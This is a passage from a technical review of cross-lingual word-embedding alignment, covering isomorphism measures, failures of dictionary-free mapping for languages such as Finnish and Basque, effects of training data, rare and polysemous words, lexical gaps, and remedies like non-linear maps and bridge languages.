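*Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?* (Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard, 2020) adds relational similarity, the simplest of the three measures. Given a list of known translations, it correlates the cosine between every two source-language words with the cosine between their translations. For unit vectors, these cosines are the off-diagonal entries of the two Gram matrices, so spaces that a rotation can match exactly score 1. In the earlier example of four words in a plane, the three good pairs alone score 1, and adding the discordant pair lowers the score to 0.73. Fully trained English and Spanish vectors score about 0.65 on frequent words, so the two spaces are far from an exact match even though words translate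 well between them.

Of the three measures, only relational similarity needs a dictionary. The other two ignore which words correspond, so they can't detect when two spaces have the same overall shape but place corresponding words in different parts of it.

The measures also disagree. For Russian and Ukrainian, which are closely related, the Gromov-Hausdorff distance is only 0.18, but the eigenvalue measure is 16.4, the worst of ten pairs. Rarer English and Spanish words translate less accurately than common ones and have lower relational similarity, yet their Gromov-Hausdorff distance is smaller, which would suggest a better match. A worst-case measure like Gromov-Hausdorff distance can depend on a single odd vector. Draganov and Skiena (2024) found in *The Shape of Word Embeddings* that one isolated string in the English vectors, "U-", distorted their comparison of cluster merging.

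Scores also depend heavily on how researchers prepare the vectors. For one pair of well-trained English and Spanish spaces, scaling and centring reduced $\Delta$ from 411 to 7.0, so a large $\Delta$ on raw vectors may have little to do with meaning.

The measures predict translation accuracy less well than early tests suggested. In those tests, the eigenvalue measure had a correlation of 0.89 with accuracy over eight language pairs, and the Gromov-Hausdorff distance had a correlation of 0.87 over ten. Dubossarsky, Vulić and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison on 556 pairs in *The Secret is in the Spectra*, and the correlations fell to between 0.28 and 0.53, depending on the method and the test dictionary. A correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation in accuracy. A measure that compares how the two spaces spread their variance over different directions did better,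 with correlations of 0.53 to 0.76.

### Finnish, Estonian and Greek without a dictionary

Søgaard and colleagues tested whether the adversarial method of Conneau and colleagues, which needs no dictionary, works on languages outside its original tests. Most of those original languages, such as Spanish and Chinese, have no case endings on nouns. Søgaard and colleagues added six languages, most of them with richer word forms, trained 300-dimensional vectors on each language's Wikipedia and tested 1,500 words per language pair. For comparison, they ran the same Procrustes refinement starting from a dictionary built automatically from all strings spelled identically in both languages.

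| Languages | P@1, no dictionary | P@1, identical spellings as anchors | Eigenvalue measure $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 81.9% | 82.6% | 2.07 |
| English–Polish | 46.8% | 52.6% | 2.56 |
| English–Hungarian | 45.1% | 46.6% | 3.27 |
| English–Turkish | 32.7% | 39.2% | 3.14 |
| English–Greek | 0.1% | 43.0% | 5.01 |
| English–Finnish | 0.1% | 28.0% | 7.33 |
| English–Estonian | 0.0% | 31.5% | 6.61 |
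| Estonian–Finnish | 29.6% | 24.4% | 3.98 |

The middle columns show that the English–Finnish map could be found. The same vectors gave 0.1% from an adversarial start and 28.0% from identical spellings. Greek improved even more, although it has its own alphabet, so the shared strings must be largely numbers and names in Latin script. The closely related Estonian and Finnish aligned with each other without any anchors.

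The team attributed the poor results to grammar. Finnish and Estonian each have more than ten cases and build words from long chains of endings, so the uses of one English noun are spread over many forms. But Hungarian also has more than ten cases, and it reached 45.1%. The team therefore added a second explanation, which was whether a language marks grammatical relations only on the dependent word, as in a noun's case ending, or also on the word it depends on. By that criterion, French should have been difficult, but it had worked well in the original tests. With so few languages, many other traits that Greek, Finnish and Estonian share would fit the results equally well.

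Two smaller findings suggest that the search was at fault. With different random seeds, about one run in ten for Greek, Finnish and Estonian did as well as Turkish, even though the languages and their grammar were the same. Reducing the vectors from 300 dimensions to 40 raised Finnish from 0.1% to 15.3% and Greek from 0.1% to 24.2%, though it lowered Spanish to 50.3%. The team guesses that the larger vectors had fitted peculiarities of each language, which made the shapes harder to match.

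### Different text and different algorithms

Without a dictionary, even English and Spanish aligned badly when their vectors came from different kinds of text. Søgaard and colleagues trained vectors on parliamentary debates, Wikipedia and medical documents, with 1.1 million sentences of each in every language. English and Spanish aligned well when both sides used the same kind of text, but P@1 was close to zero otherwise. Matching identically spelled words gave decent results in many of the mismatched cases. Using less text also lowered English–Spanish accuracy, from about 81% to 47% with Wikipedia on both sides.

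The training algorithm mattered just as much. When the Spanish vectors came from CBOW, which predicts a word from its neighbours, instead of skip-gram, which predicts the neighbours from the word, P@1 fell from 81.9% to zero. The Spanish CBOW vectors matched human ratings of word similarity about as well as the skip-gram vectors did, so the drop was not due to poor vectors. By contrast, changing the number of neighbouring words that skip-gram considers from 2 to 10 on one side lowered P@1 by less than a point.

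Hartmann, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2018), in *Why is unsupervised alignment of English embeddings from different algorithms so hard?*, removed language difference by aligning English with English. They trained vectors with five algorithms on two non-overlapping samples of English Wikipedia, each of more than 400 million words. The correct match for each word was the same word in the other space. When both spaces came from the same algorithm, the adversarial method matched more than 99% of words, even across the two samples. It matched none when the algorithms differed, even if both had trained on the same text.

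A Procrustes map fitted on 5,000 known pairs matched between 96.7% and 99.9% of words across every combination of algorithms, so a nearly perfect rotation existed in each case, but the adversarial search never found it. Scaling and centring the vectors didn't help. In these runs the discriminator, the network that tries to tell mapped vectors from real ones, soon did so reliably, and the map never recovered. Hartmann and colleagues' best explanation is that the search gets trapped in one of many poor solutions, but they present the problem as open.

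The same could happen with two neural networks trained by different methods. Failure to match them without anchor pairs is weak evidence that they represent different things, because two sets of English word vectors can also fail to match. This is an argument by analogy, but it assumes only that the representations have a geometry and that the search for a match can fail, and both are true when researchers compare networks.

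### Fifteen languages other than English

Nearly all of these tests had English on one side. Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2019) argue in *Should All Cross-Lingual Embeddings Speak English?* that this makes the task too easy, because English has little inflection and far more text than other languages. They also found that English is often not the best hub (the space that stays fixed while the others move), though it is the usual choice. The choice of hub changed P@1 by more than ten points for some distant pairs, but the average across 90 pairs was 37.3% with the best hub and 36.0% with English.

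In *Do We Really Need Fully Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Embeddings?* (2019), Vulić, Glavaš and colleagues chose 15 languages from many families, including Basque, Georgian, Hebrew, Korean, Thai and Turkish but not English. They translated in both directions between every pair, which gives 210 tests. To start without a dictionary, they used the method of Artetxe and colleagues, which matches words by their sorted lists of similarities and had proved much more reliable than the adversarial one. They scored the results by mean reciprocal rank, in which a correct translation counts 1 in first place, 1/2 in second, 1/3 in third and so on, averaged over the test words.

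Of the 210 tests, 87 failed, scoring 0.01 or lower in all five runs. All 14 tests from Korean and all 14 from Thai failed, as did ten of the 14 from Basque, but only two of the 14 from Catalan did. The team then replaced the automatic start with a small real dictionary and kept the rest of the procedure. With 500 or 1,000 word pairs, no test failed. The score for Indonesian to Thai rose from 0.000 to 0.188 with 500 pairs and 0.226 with 1,000, and the score for Korean to Turkish rose from 0.000 to 0.264 and 0.279. The dictionary start scored higher than the automatic one in all 210 tests, even where the automatic one had worked. The team repeated the experiment with debates, Wikipedia and medical text, and 500 pairs again gave good maps.

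Some languages still scored much lower than others when the alignment started from a real dictionary. With 5,000 word pairs and the best procedure, translations from Hungarian averaged 0.374 and those from Catalan 0.356, while Korean averaged 0.251, Basque 0.244 and Thai 0.148. A bad starting point can't explain these lower scores, so they are better evidence that the embedding spaces differ in shape. They don't show why, because the languages also differ in grammar, ancestry and the amount of text available for training.

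### How much of the difference is a shortage of text

In 2020, Vulić and colleagues tested whether poor training could explain the poor alignment that others had blamed on differences between languages. When English is mapped to many other languages, accuracy rises with the size of the target language's Wikipedia, with a correlation of 0.72. But languages unrelated to English also tend to have small Wikipedias, so the correlation can't separate the two causes. The team therefore took languages with plenty of text and trained their embeddings on less of it.

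In one study, researchers trained Spanish, Arabic and Japanese vectors on samples ranging from 10,000 to 15 million sentences, then mapped English onto each language using a bilingual dictionary of 1,000 or 5,000 word pairs. In all three languages, translation and relational similarity improved as the sample grew. More training had a similar effect. Researchers usually run the same number of passes over every language's text, so vectors for a language with little text receive far fewer updates, and training may stop before their geometry has stabilized.

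The clearest control again aligned English with English, this time with less training text on one side. That side needed about 1 million sentences before frequent words matched perfectly and about 5 million before less frequent ones did, so language difference is not the only obstacle. The Wikipedias in Amharic, Yoruba and Khmer are comparable in size to 50,000 Spanish sentences, and even English vectors trained on that little text would align badly with other English vectors.

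Languages with little text can align badly even with close relatives. Anastasopoulos and Neubig mapped ten languages into a common space and tested word translation between them. From Portuguese, 88.1% of translations into Spanish were right, but only 37.1% of those into Galician, which is at least as close to Portuguese but has much less text. From Russian, accuracy was 50.3% for Czech and 12.8% for Belarusian, although Belarusian is the closer relative. Part of each gap may come from the tests, because the team had to extract the Galician and Belarusian dictionaries automatically from translated sentences.

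The quality of the text may matter too. English and Swedish are both Germanic languages, yet their Gromov-Hausdorff distance is 0.46, slightly more than the 0.44 for English and Russian. Vulić and colleagues mention that a bot wrote most of the articles in the Swedish Wikipedia. This could explain the larger distance, though nobody seems to have tested it.

Current language models show a similar pattern. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) compares how Llama and Qwen models represent different languages. In many layers, the less text a language has, the more its vectors point in similar directions, which makes them harder to tell apart. This relation holds across the whole range, from the languages with the least text to those with the most. It is a correlation, but the languages within each model share one architecture and one training run, so some of the differences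 between separately trained word vectors can't explain it.

### Spanish brought down to the level of Basque

Vulić and colleagues compared Spanish with Basque to find out how much of the gap between two languages comes from text. Their speakers are neighbours, so their Wikipedias should cover similar topics, but Basque has no known relatives and a very different grammar. The team mapped English onto both and removed one advantage of Spanish at a time. They first used text samples of equal size for both languages, then chose articles on the same topics (14.3 million words per language), and finally replaced every word with its dictionary form, so that inflection no longer split a word into many variants. The scores are mean reciprocal ranks.

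| Text used for training | Spanish | Basque | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each full Wikipedia | 0.757 | 0.466 | 0.291 |
| Random samples of equal size | 0.662 | 0.411 | 0.251 |
| Samples of equal size on the same topics | 0.663 | 0.420 | 0.243 |
| The same samples, without inflection | 0.533 | 0.404 | 0.129 |

The paper emphasizes that the gap between the Spanish and Basque scores shrank from 0.291 to 0.129. But most of the reduction came from the last step, removing inflection, which lowered the Spanish score by 0.130 and the Basque score by 0.016. If Basque inflection had been the obstacle, removing it should have raised the Basque score. Matching the Wikipedia samples in size and topic closed only 0.048 of the gap, and moved Basque from 62% of the Spanish score to 63%. For this pair, the experiment doesn't support the view that the amount of text explains most of the difference.

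The comparison with Quechua, an indigenous language of the Andes, looks more dramatic. With full Wikipedias, Spanish scored 0.572 and Quechua 0.066. (Spanish scored lower than before because the team gave it a smaller and poorer dictionary to match the Quechua one.) When they cut Spanish to the roughly 400,000 words available for Quechua, it scored 0.037, below Quechua's 0.054. This shows that too little text is enough to ruin the alignment of an easy language. We still can't tell whether Quechua would align as well as Spanish if it had more text, because at that size both maps are nearly useless and would hide any difference between the languages.

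Results for the remaining pairs are mixed. Matching the samples closed the gap between Galician (0.671) and Spanish (0.669), but the two languages are closely related, so this is little evidence about the effect of distance. The gap between Bengali and Tamil, which come from unrelated families, fell from 0.101 to 0.065 with matched samples and to 0.031 without inflection. As with Basque, the last drop came mainly from the stronger language, Bengali, getting worse.

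Vulić and colleagues conclude that differences in accuracy come mostly from the amount of text and training, though how these interact with language type also matters. Their experiments on Spanish, Arabic, Japanese and English show that undertrained vectors align badly in any language. But the claim that text explains most of the gap between distant languages depends on the matched comparisons, and the most informative of these, Basque, is evidence against it.

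### Why 1.7 billion words did not rescue Finnish

One result from 2018 seems to contradict the emphasis on data. Søgaard and colleagues' Finnish vectors came from only 12 million words, compared with 363 million for Spanish, so they tried again with a Finnish web corpus of 1.7 billion words, about as large as the English Wikipedia they used. P@1 was still 0.0, and they concluded that a shortage of text couldn't explain the failure. Two years later, the same three researchers, now with Vulić as lead author, attributed most failures to text and training, and cited their 2018 paper as an example of overemphasizing language differences.

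The two experiments tested different things. The 2018 run on the large corpus used the adversarial start, and more Finnish text did not help that search find a map. The 2020 experiments fitted every map on a real dictionary, which removed the search for a start, and measured how well the best rotation worked. More text can improve the shape of a space without making a fragile search succeed.

Other results support this reading. Identical spellings had already produced a working Finnish map from just 12 million words. In tests by Artetxe and colleagues, the adversarial code never worked for Finnish, while their own method, which starts without a dictionary, always did. Both methods used the same vectors, so the failure came from the adversarial search.

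The 2018 test replaced Finnish Wikipedia with a larger corpus of web text, while the English side apparently remained Wikipedia. The same paper shows that a mismatch between kinds of text can bring even English–Spanish results down to near zero without a dictionary. The larger corpus may therefore have removed one obstacle but introduced this mismatch.

So the run with 1.7 billion words isn't evidence for or against the importance of data for the quality of a fitted map. Its P@1 of zero came from a failed search, which doesn't show how well the best rotation would have done. A direct test would be to fit maps with the same dictionary on small and large Finnish corpora of the same kind, then compare them.

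### What remains for the languages themselves

Failed searches, mismatched text and undertrained vectors probably don't explain all of the difference between languages. The best controlled evidence is the gap of 0.243 between Spanish and Basque, measured with equal amounts of text on the same topics. Vulić and colleagues suggest that the 0.129 left after removing inflection may reflect the remaining differences in language type. Other factors could still contribute to either number, such as the quality of the Basque articles or test dictionary.

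Dubossarsky and colleagues studied a larger sample of 420 language pairs. Their best single measure of shape had a correlation of 0.79 with the accuracy of a dictionary-based map. The correlation rose to 0.91 when they added a second measure of shape and the distances between the languages in ancestry, grammar and geography. All three distances improved the prediction significantly, so linguistic distance adds information that their measures of shape don't capture. Part of this effect may come from differences in data, since European languages that are close to one another tend to have large Wikipedias on similar subjects.

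Draganov and Skiena asked whether the differences in shape contain information about the languages or are only training errors. They took vectors for 81 Indo-European languages and discarded the words, leaving each language as a cloud of 10,000 unlabelled points. They then grew balls around the points and compared how clusters merged and how loops and hollow spaces appeared in each cloud. This gave a distance between each pair of languages, which they used to build family trees and compare them with the accepted one. Of 864 combinations of settings and tests, 484 gave a tree closer to the accepted tree than at least 95% of trees with shuffled labels, where chance would give about 43. The combinations aren't independent, so the total overstates the evidence, but the best individual trees were also far better than chance. The results were strongest for the 50 languages with the largest Wikipedias,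 which makes it less likely that a few languages with badly trained vectors produced the pattern.

Random training errors would not follow the history of languages, so at least some of the difference in shape is systematic. But the trees were far from accurate, and a systematic difference need not come from grammar or meaning. Speakers of related languages often live near each other and write about similar things, and related languages may also have similar amounts of text. Draganov and Skiena acknowledge that more careful training might make the spaces more alike and remove the family pattern. They argue that even then, someone would have to explain why the quality of the vectors follows the ancestry of the languages.

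## Rare words, words with several senses and words with no counterpart

P@1 is an average, so some kinds of word can be mistranslated repeatedly without lowering it much. This happens even between English and Spanish. A word may be so rare that its vector is inaccurate, it may have senses that the other language divides among several words, or it may have no counterpart in the other language.

### Too few contexts

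Take again the word "ocelot", occurring six times in some collection of text. As a simplification, suppose that its vector is the average of what its contexts contribute, and that each context contributes the word's true direction, with length 1, plus random noise of length $\sigma$. Averaging over $n$ contexts shrinks the noise to about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. In a space of hundreds of dimensions, random noise is almost perpendicular to the true vector, so the cosine between the estimated vector and the true one is about

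$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/n}}$$

With $\sigma=3$, a word with 600 contexts has a cosine of 0.99 with its true vector, and a word with six contexts has a cosine of 0.63. If the Spanish translation is equally rare, both vectors contain this much error, and the cosine between them is only about 0.40 even after a perfect rotation. Any other Spanish word with a cosine of 0.45 would then be mistaken for the translation.

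In their 2020 experiments, Vulić and colleagues tested 300 English words from each of three frequency bands: the 5,000 most frequent words, ranks 10,000 to 20,000, and ranks 20,000 to 50,000. They translated the words into Spanish by hand. As they trained the Spanish vectors on more text, scores for the frequent words levelled off at 1 to 2 million sentences, but scores for the other two bands kept rising until about 10 million. A Wikipedia the size of the Latvian or Croatian one is therefore large enough for frequent words, but rarer words need one the size of the Catalan or Ukrainian Wikipedia.

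Even with more text, rarer words still did worse. With both full Wikipedias and a dictionary of 5,000 pairs, the mean reciprocal rank was 0.759 for the most frequent band, 0.685 for the middle band and 0.658 for the least frequent. When the team aligned English with English, the less frequent words eventually matched perfectly, so noise probably isn't the only reason that rarer words do worse between English and Spanish.

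Words ranked around 50,000 are still fairly common. Czarnowska, Ruder and colleagues (2019) tested much rarer words in *Don't Forget the Long Tail!*. They built dictionaries containing most of the inflected forms of every word for pairs of Slavic and Romance languages, and used orthogonal maps to translate the words. From Catalan to Portuguese, accuracy was 83% for the 10,000 most frequent words and 40% for words ranked between 200,000 and 300,000.

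Many of these rare words are unusual forms of common verbs. A person who knows the Spanish verb "hablar" ("to speak") can translate "hablaréis" without having seen it before. The vectors came from fastText, which builds a word's vector from those of its letter sequences, and "hablaréis" shares sequences with "hablar" and with other verbs in the same tense. The shared sequences seem to help only with common grammatical forms. From French to Spanish, accuracy was 56.7% for singular nouns, 50.6% for infinitives, 34.7% for verbs in the third-person plural future and 1.5% for second-person plural commands. Accuracy on commands was low even when the verb was common.

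Czarnowska and colleagues then limited the program's choices to forms of the correct verb, noun or adjective. French–Spanish accuracy rose from 47.8% to 78.0%, so the program still chose the wrong form 22% of the time. They also tried pairing words in training only if their grammatical forms matched. This raised accuracy for every pair of Romance languages, by 2.4 percentage points for French–Spanish, but lowered it for Ukrainian–Russian from 68.4% to 61.1%.

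Rare words also cause trouble as candidate translations, since most of the stray strings that acted as hubs for Dinu and colleagues were rare. Deleting all rare words from the candidate list would remove these hubs, but also the correct translations of many rare words. Dinu and colleagues instead corrected for hubs while keeping the full list, and the correction helped words of medium and low frequency most.

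### A map fitted on other words

Because rare words have noisy vectors, researchers fit maps mainly on frequent ones. When Dinu and colleagues enlarged their seed dictionary from 5,000 to 20,000 pairs by adding less frequent words, P@1 fell from 30.3% to 25.1%. With the hub correction, P@1 stayed near 38%, which suggests that the extra pairs lowered accuracy mostly by making hubs worse. *A Discriminative Latent-Variable Model for Bilingual Lexicon Induction* (2018) describes a program that enlarges its own dictionary and gives each word at most one translation. Limiting this dictionary to the 40,000 most frequent words of each language raised English–Hindi accuracy from 10.5% to 31.8%.

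A rare word is therefore translated using a map fitted to other words. This works if the same map fits the whole space. Nakashole and Flauger (2018), in *Characterizing Departures from Linearity in Word Translation*, tested whether it does. They chose English words such as "multivitamins" and "dinosaur" and defined the neighbourhood of each as all words with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to it. They fitted a separate linear map from English to German in each neighbourhood, and a global map on all the neighbourhoods together. The table gives the share of 500 test words whose ten nearest candidates included a correct translation.

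| Neighbourhood | Cosine with "multivitamins" | Global map | Map from "multivitamins" | Neighbourhood's own map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| multivitamins | 1.00 | 58.3% | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| antibiotic | 0.60 | 61.1% | 67.3% | 72.7% |
| disease | 0.45 | 69.3% | 59.2% | 73.4% |
| dinosaur | 0.24 | 63.2% | 14.7% | 77.1% |
| Copenhagen | 0.11 | 38.5% | 31.2% | 67.4% |

The map trained near "multivitamins" gets less accurate for words farther away, and Nakashole and Flauger conclude that no single linear map fits the whole space. The 14.7% is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Their maps were not restricted to rotations, and words about vitamins and medicines probably vary along only some of the space's directions. The training pairs would then barely constrain the map in the other directions, so it could fail on words about dinosaurs even if one linear map did fit the whole space.

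The comparison with the global map is better evidence. That map was trained on the same 990 dinosaur pairs and thousands of others, yet it scored 63.2%, while the local map scored 77.1%. If one linear map suited all regions, the additional pairs should have raised the score or left it unchanged. The training method may explain part of the difference, because it compares each correct translation with a randomly chosen wrong one. Within a single neighbourhood, the wrong words are more similar to the right one, which makes them more useful for training.

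Nakashole and Flauger repeated the test with Portuguese and Swedish. In all three languages, local maps had the largest advantage over the global map around names: 67.4% against 38.5% for "Copenhagen", 72.3% against 44.0% for "Giovannini" in Portuguese, and 57.1% against 24.3% for "Kristoffersen" in Swedish. Around some of the scientific terms in the Swedish test, the global map did slightly better. So the best map changes from region to region, but how much it changes depends heavily on the kind of word.

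### Several senses in one vector

The French command "parlez!" ("speak!") has the same form as "parlez" in "vous parlez" ("you speak"), while Spanish has separate forms, "hablad" for the command and "habláis" for the statement. Czarnowska and colleagues suspect that shared forms affect the quality of the vectors, which may partly explain why commands did so badly. Their vectors came from Wikipedia, where commands are scarce, so the vector for "parlez" must mostly reflect statements.

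A word's single vector is roughly an average of its senses, weighted by how often each occurs. Suppose that the financial sense of "bank" points in the direction $(1,0)$ and the riverside sense in the direction $(0,1)$. After a perfect rotation, the Spanish "banco" lies at $(1,0)$ and "orilla" ("riverside") at $(0,1)$. If the two senses are equally common in English, the vector for "bank" is

$$\tfrac12(1,0)+\tfrac12(0,1)=(0.5,\,0.5)$$

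which has a cosine of 0.71 with both Spanish words. Any word that happens to lie between them ranks above both correct translations. If 80% of the uses are financial, the vector is $(0.8,0.2)$, with a cosine of 0.97 with "banco" and 0.24 with "orilla". The program then translates "bank" correctly in the financial sense, but a great many words about money will rank above "orilla".

"Banco" also has a second sense, "bench". If that sense has a third direction, perpendicular to the other two, and each word divides its uses equally between its two senses, then "bank" is $(0.5,0.5,0)$ and "banco" is $(0.5,0,0.5)$. Their cosine is only 0.50, even though any dictionary translates one as the other. With an 80–20 division in both languages it would be 0.94, so a minor second sense does little harm to the main translation. No rotation can repair the mismatch, because "bank" is similar to "river" but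 "banco" is not similar to "río", so the two languages' Gram matrices differ.

Languages differ throughout the vocabulary in which senses share a word. In *Aligning Alignments*, Karidi, Grossman and Abend (2024) point out that the English "right" and the German "recht" can mean either "correct" or a direction, but the Arabic "yamin" means only the direction. In *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020) give the example of the Hungarian "hét", which means both "seven" and "week".

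### Measuring one word at a time

A rotation is a poor way to tell whether two particular words mean the same thing. Karidi, Grossman and Abend note in *Locally Measuring Cross-lingual Lexical Alignment* that the best overall fit may misplace some words because this improves the fit of a larger group. Thompson and colleagues had avoided this problem by comparing words' neighbourhoods without fitting any map. They used the words for 1,010 everyday meanings in 41 languages, with vectors trained on each language's Wikipedia.

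The alignment score for "beautiful" and the French "beau", for example, starts from the 100 words on the list that are closest to "beautiful". Each neighbour's cosine with "beautiful" is paired with the cosine between its French translation and "beau". The score is the correlation between these two sets of cosines, averaged with the result of the same procedure from French to English. "Colourful", "love" and "delicate" have cosines of 0.55, 0.53 and 0.51 with "beautiful", but their French translations have cosines of only 0.22, 0.32 and 0.20 with "beau", which lowers the score.

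The best-aligned words were numbers, words for time such as "day" and "week", and words for close relatives, with scores between 0.49 and 0.84. "Food" scored 0.42, "dog" 0.37, "sad" 0.32, "move" 0.14 and "feather" 0.12. Whether a word named something people can see and touch had no measurable effect on its alignment. Thompson and colleagues suggest that alignment depends instead on the internal structure of the group a word belongs to. "Five" is related to "ten" in the same way in every language that counts in tens, a few distinctions, such as sex and generation, organise the words for close relatives, and the months follow one another in a repeating cycle.

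When the team compared English vectors from two different text collections, identical words scored an average of 0.53 rather than 1, and "rustle" scored zero. A score of 0.37 for "dog" is therefore quite high, and some of the low scores must be noise. But noise alone would not explain why languages whose speakers share more customs had better-aligned words, even after the team allowed for geography and common ancestry. People from similar cultures may also write similar encyclopedias, which could raise the scores, though the main findings held up with vectors trained on film subtitles.

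The scores are more informative about groups of words than about single words. Their correlation with people's ratings of how well 201 Dutch and English words translate each other was 0.33, and it rose to 0.60 when the team averaged across the words in each domain, such as animals or the body. Karidi and colleagues computed the scores for 16 languages in several ways, including with vectors from a multilingual language model, where a word's vector changes with the sentence. The versions correlated with one another at only about 0.5 for single words, but at up to 0.93 for domains. Numbers, time and kinship again scored highest.

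Some individual scores have a sensible explanation. "Pig" is less well aligned between English and Arabic than between English and German. Its neighbours in English and German include foods such as butter and salt, while in Arabic they are all animals, perhaps because Islam forbids pork. "Brother" is less well aligned between English and Hebrew, possibly because the Hebrew word also means "hearth".

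It is less clear whether words with many senses align worse in general. Thompson and colleagues found that they do, using a database that records which meanings share a word. Karidi and colleagues estimated how many senses each word has by clustering up to 1,000 of its vectors, taken from different sentences. They describe multiple senses as lowering alignment, but in their results, words with more clusters aligned slightly better, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.31. The clusters may reflect the variety of a word's contexts more than its distinct meanings.

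### Words with no counterpart

The Spanish word "dedo" covers both fingers and toes, and English has no everyday word for both. Vulić and colleagues cite it as an example that breaks the isomorphism between languages, though they consider such cases relatively rare. The vector for "dedo" blends the contexts of "finger" and "toe", much as the vector for "bank" blends the contexts of its separate senses. But Spanish speakers have one broad meaning in mind for "dedo", and you can't tell from the vector alone whether a word has two senses or one broad one.

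Translating "finger" and "toe" into Spanish causes no problem, since both become "dedo". When translating "dedo" into English, the program has to return one word, probably "finger", because people write more about fingers. That answer matches a test dictionary that lists "finger", so the mistake appears only when somebody translates a sentence where "dedo" means "toe".

Kinship vocabulary has many gaps of this kind. Karidi and colleagues use a database that records 37,370 of them in 699 languages. Many languages have no general word for "cousin", only separate words that depend on sex, age or the side of the family. Nearest-neighbour retrieval would return one of these narrower words, and a reader who doesn't know the language would have no reason to doubt it.

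When a word has no counterpart, the wrong word returned is often plausible, because the nearest words tend to concern the same subject. Plausible errors can also occur when a translation exists. Dinu and colleagues found that the plain nearest-neighbour method translated "killers" as "violentatori" ("rapists"), although Italian also uses the word "killer". "Violentatori" was a hub, among the 20 nearest neighbours of 64 English words. This error is harder to notice than a date given as the translation of "backwardness", because "killers" and "violentatori" both refer to violent criminals. The paper's hub correction found the right word in this case, but when a word has no counterpart, better retrieval can only replace one wrong answer with another.

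Accuracy figures also leave out these failures. Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026) observe in *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* that P@1 can't apply to a word that has no correct translation. The test therefore excludes such words. If one word in ten has no counterpart, a program that scores 80% on the others is right for only 72% of the whole vocabulary.

Jung and colleagues tested whether a word with no counterpart is less similar than usual to its nearest neighbour in the other language. They used Korean and English adjectives for emotions, from a hand-made dataset that marks 19 Korean and 27 English words as having no single-word translation. They put each word into the sentence "I am X", or its Korean equivalent, and recorded its vector inside language models trained on both languages. They then measured each word's similarity to its nearest neighbour in the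 other language using the CSLS score, which corrects for hubs.

They did this in 4,000 versions of the embedding space for each language, varying the model, the layer, the treatment of the vectors and the words set aside for testing. Gap words tended to score lower than translatable words in 94% of the versions for Korean and 97% for English. The effect is therefore consistent, but these percentages don't measure its size. A classifier that combined the scores from different versions rated a random gap word as more likely to be a gap word than a random translatable one 81% of the time for Korean and 76% for English.

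At the threshold the team recommends, the classifier flagged 18 of the 19 Korean gap words and 26 of the 27 English ones, along with a fair number of words that do have translations. The Korean word it missed has two meanings, "enraged" and "in one's glory", only one of which lacks an English word, and a single test sentence could not separate them. The English word it missed was the compound "lovesick". The high counts depend on the penalty for the classifier's complexity, which the team chose after comparing results on these same words. With a much weaker penalty, the classifier flagged only 11 of the Korean words and 19 of the English ones.

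The gap words stood out more clearly when the team used the original vectors than when it first fitted a rotation. A Procrustes rotation fitted on fewer than 200 word pairs translated almost all of those pairs correctly, but only 16 to 20% of new words. Without a rotation, about 42% of new words were translated correctly. The vectors had more dimensions than there were training pairs, so the rotation could match those pairs almost perfectly and still be wrong for other words. The team could skip the rotation only because each model had learned Korean and English together, in a single space.

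A word that has a counterpart can still get a low similarity score if its vector is noisy or it has a second sense. Jung and colleagues therefore recommend that bilingual experts check every flagged word and look separately at compounds and words with several meanings.

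## What improved translation, and what it predicts for concept maps

Remedies for bad alignment differ mainly in what they require. Some need only a short list of known translations, while others need text in a third language, control over how the vectors are trained, or millions of translated sentences. This matters for concept maps because a researcher matching a finished AI model to human concepts can collect more anchor pairs but usually can't retrain the model.

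### More pairs or a more flexible map

In a 2019 study of 15 languages by Vulić and colleagues, every test that had failed without a dictionary succeeded with a few hundred word pairs, but only because the program used the pairs well. A plain Procrustes map fitted on 5,000 pairs, with every vector scaled to length one, had a mean reciprocal rank that averaged 0.201 over the 210 tests. Centring the vectors, evening out their variance across directions before the fit and reweighting the directions afterwards raised the average to 0.286. With only 1,000 pairs, the same procedure scored 0.101. Most of that loss disappeared when the program also enlarged its own dictionary, adding only words that were each other's nearest neighbours. The average for translations from Basque then fell only from 0.244 to 0.212 when the starting dictionary shrank from 5,000 pairs to 1,000.

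If two spaces differ in shape, a non-linear map, which can bend a space, should fit better than a rotation. For each language, *LNMap* (Mohiuddin, Bari and Joty, 2020) trained an autoencoder, a network that turns a word vector into an internal code and then rebuilds the vector from that code. Another network, also non-linear, mapped codes from one language to the other. Training penalized differences between a code and the result of mapping it to the other language and back, as well as errors in rebuilding the original word vector from that result. The table compares the average P@1 of the best linear method and the better version of LNMap for translation to and from English.

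| Languages and map | 1,000 pairs | 5,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ten low-resource languages, linear | 38.2% | 45.8% |
| Ten low-resource languages, LNMap | 43.4% | 46.9% |
| Five well-resourced languages, linear | 66.0% | 70.4% |
| Five well-resourced languages, LNMap | 68.8% | 69.9% |

For the ten low-resource languages, which include Finnish, Tamil and Hindi, 4,000 extra pairs improved the best linear score by 7.6 points. The non-linear map added 5.2 points with the small dictionary and 1.1 with the large one. The 5.2-point gain may overstate the benefit of the non-linear map. On the same tests, the linear method of Artetxe and colleagues averaged 41.5% with no dictionary, despite scoring zero in both directions for Tamil. Vulić and colleagues found that this method always does better when it starts from a real dictionary, so with 1,000 pairs it might well have come close to LNMap.

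Local maps like those of Nakashole and Flauger require even more pairs, because each neighbourhood needs its own set. A researcher who has hundreds of pairs for every region of the space has already solved much of the mapping problem.

### A related language as a bridge

Nepali has little text and is only distantly related to English, but it is close to Hindi, and many sentences are available in both Hindi and English. Sannigrahi and Read (2022), in *Isomorphic Cross-lingual Embeddings for Low-Resource Languages*, therefore aligned Nepali with English through Hindi. They mapped Nepali vectors onto Hindi ones without a dictionary, trained Hindi and English vectors together on 1.5 million translated sentences, and then mapped the adjusted Nepali vectors onto the adjusted English ones. They did the same for four other languages, then repeated the procedure with less suitable intermediate languages.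 The scores are P@1 for translation into English.

| Source language | No bridge | Close relative as bridge | Poor bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nepali | 52.3% | 58.4% (Hindi) | 30.5% (Estonian) |
| Finnish | 61.9% | 65.2% (Estonian) | 38.1% (Hindi) |
| Romanian | 61.6% | 64.5% (Italian) | 42.6% (German) |
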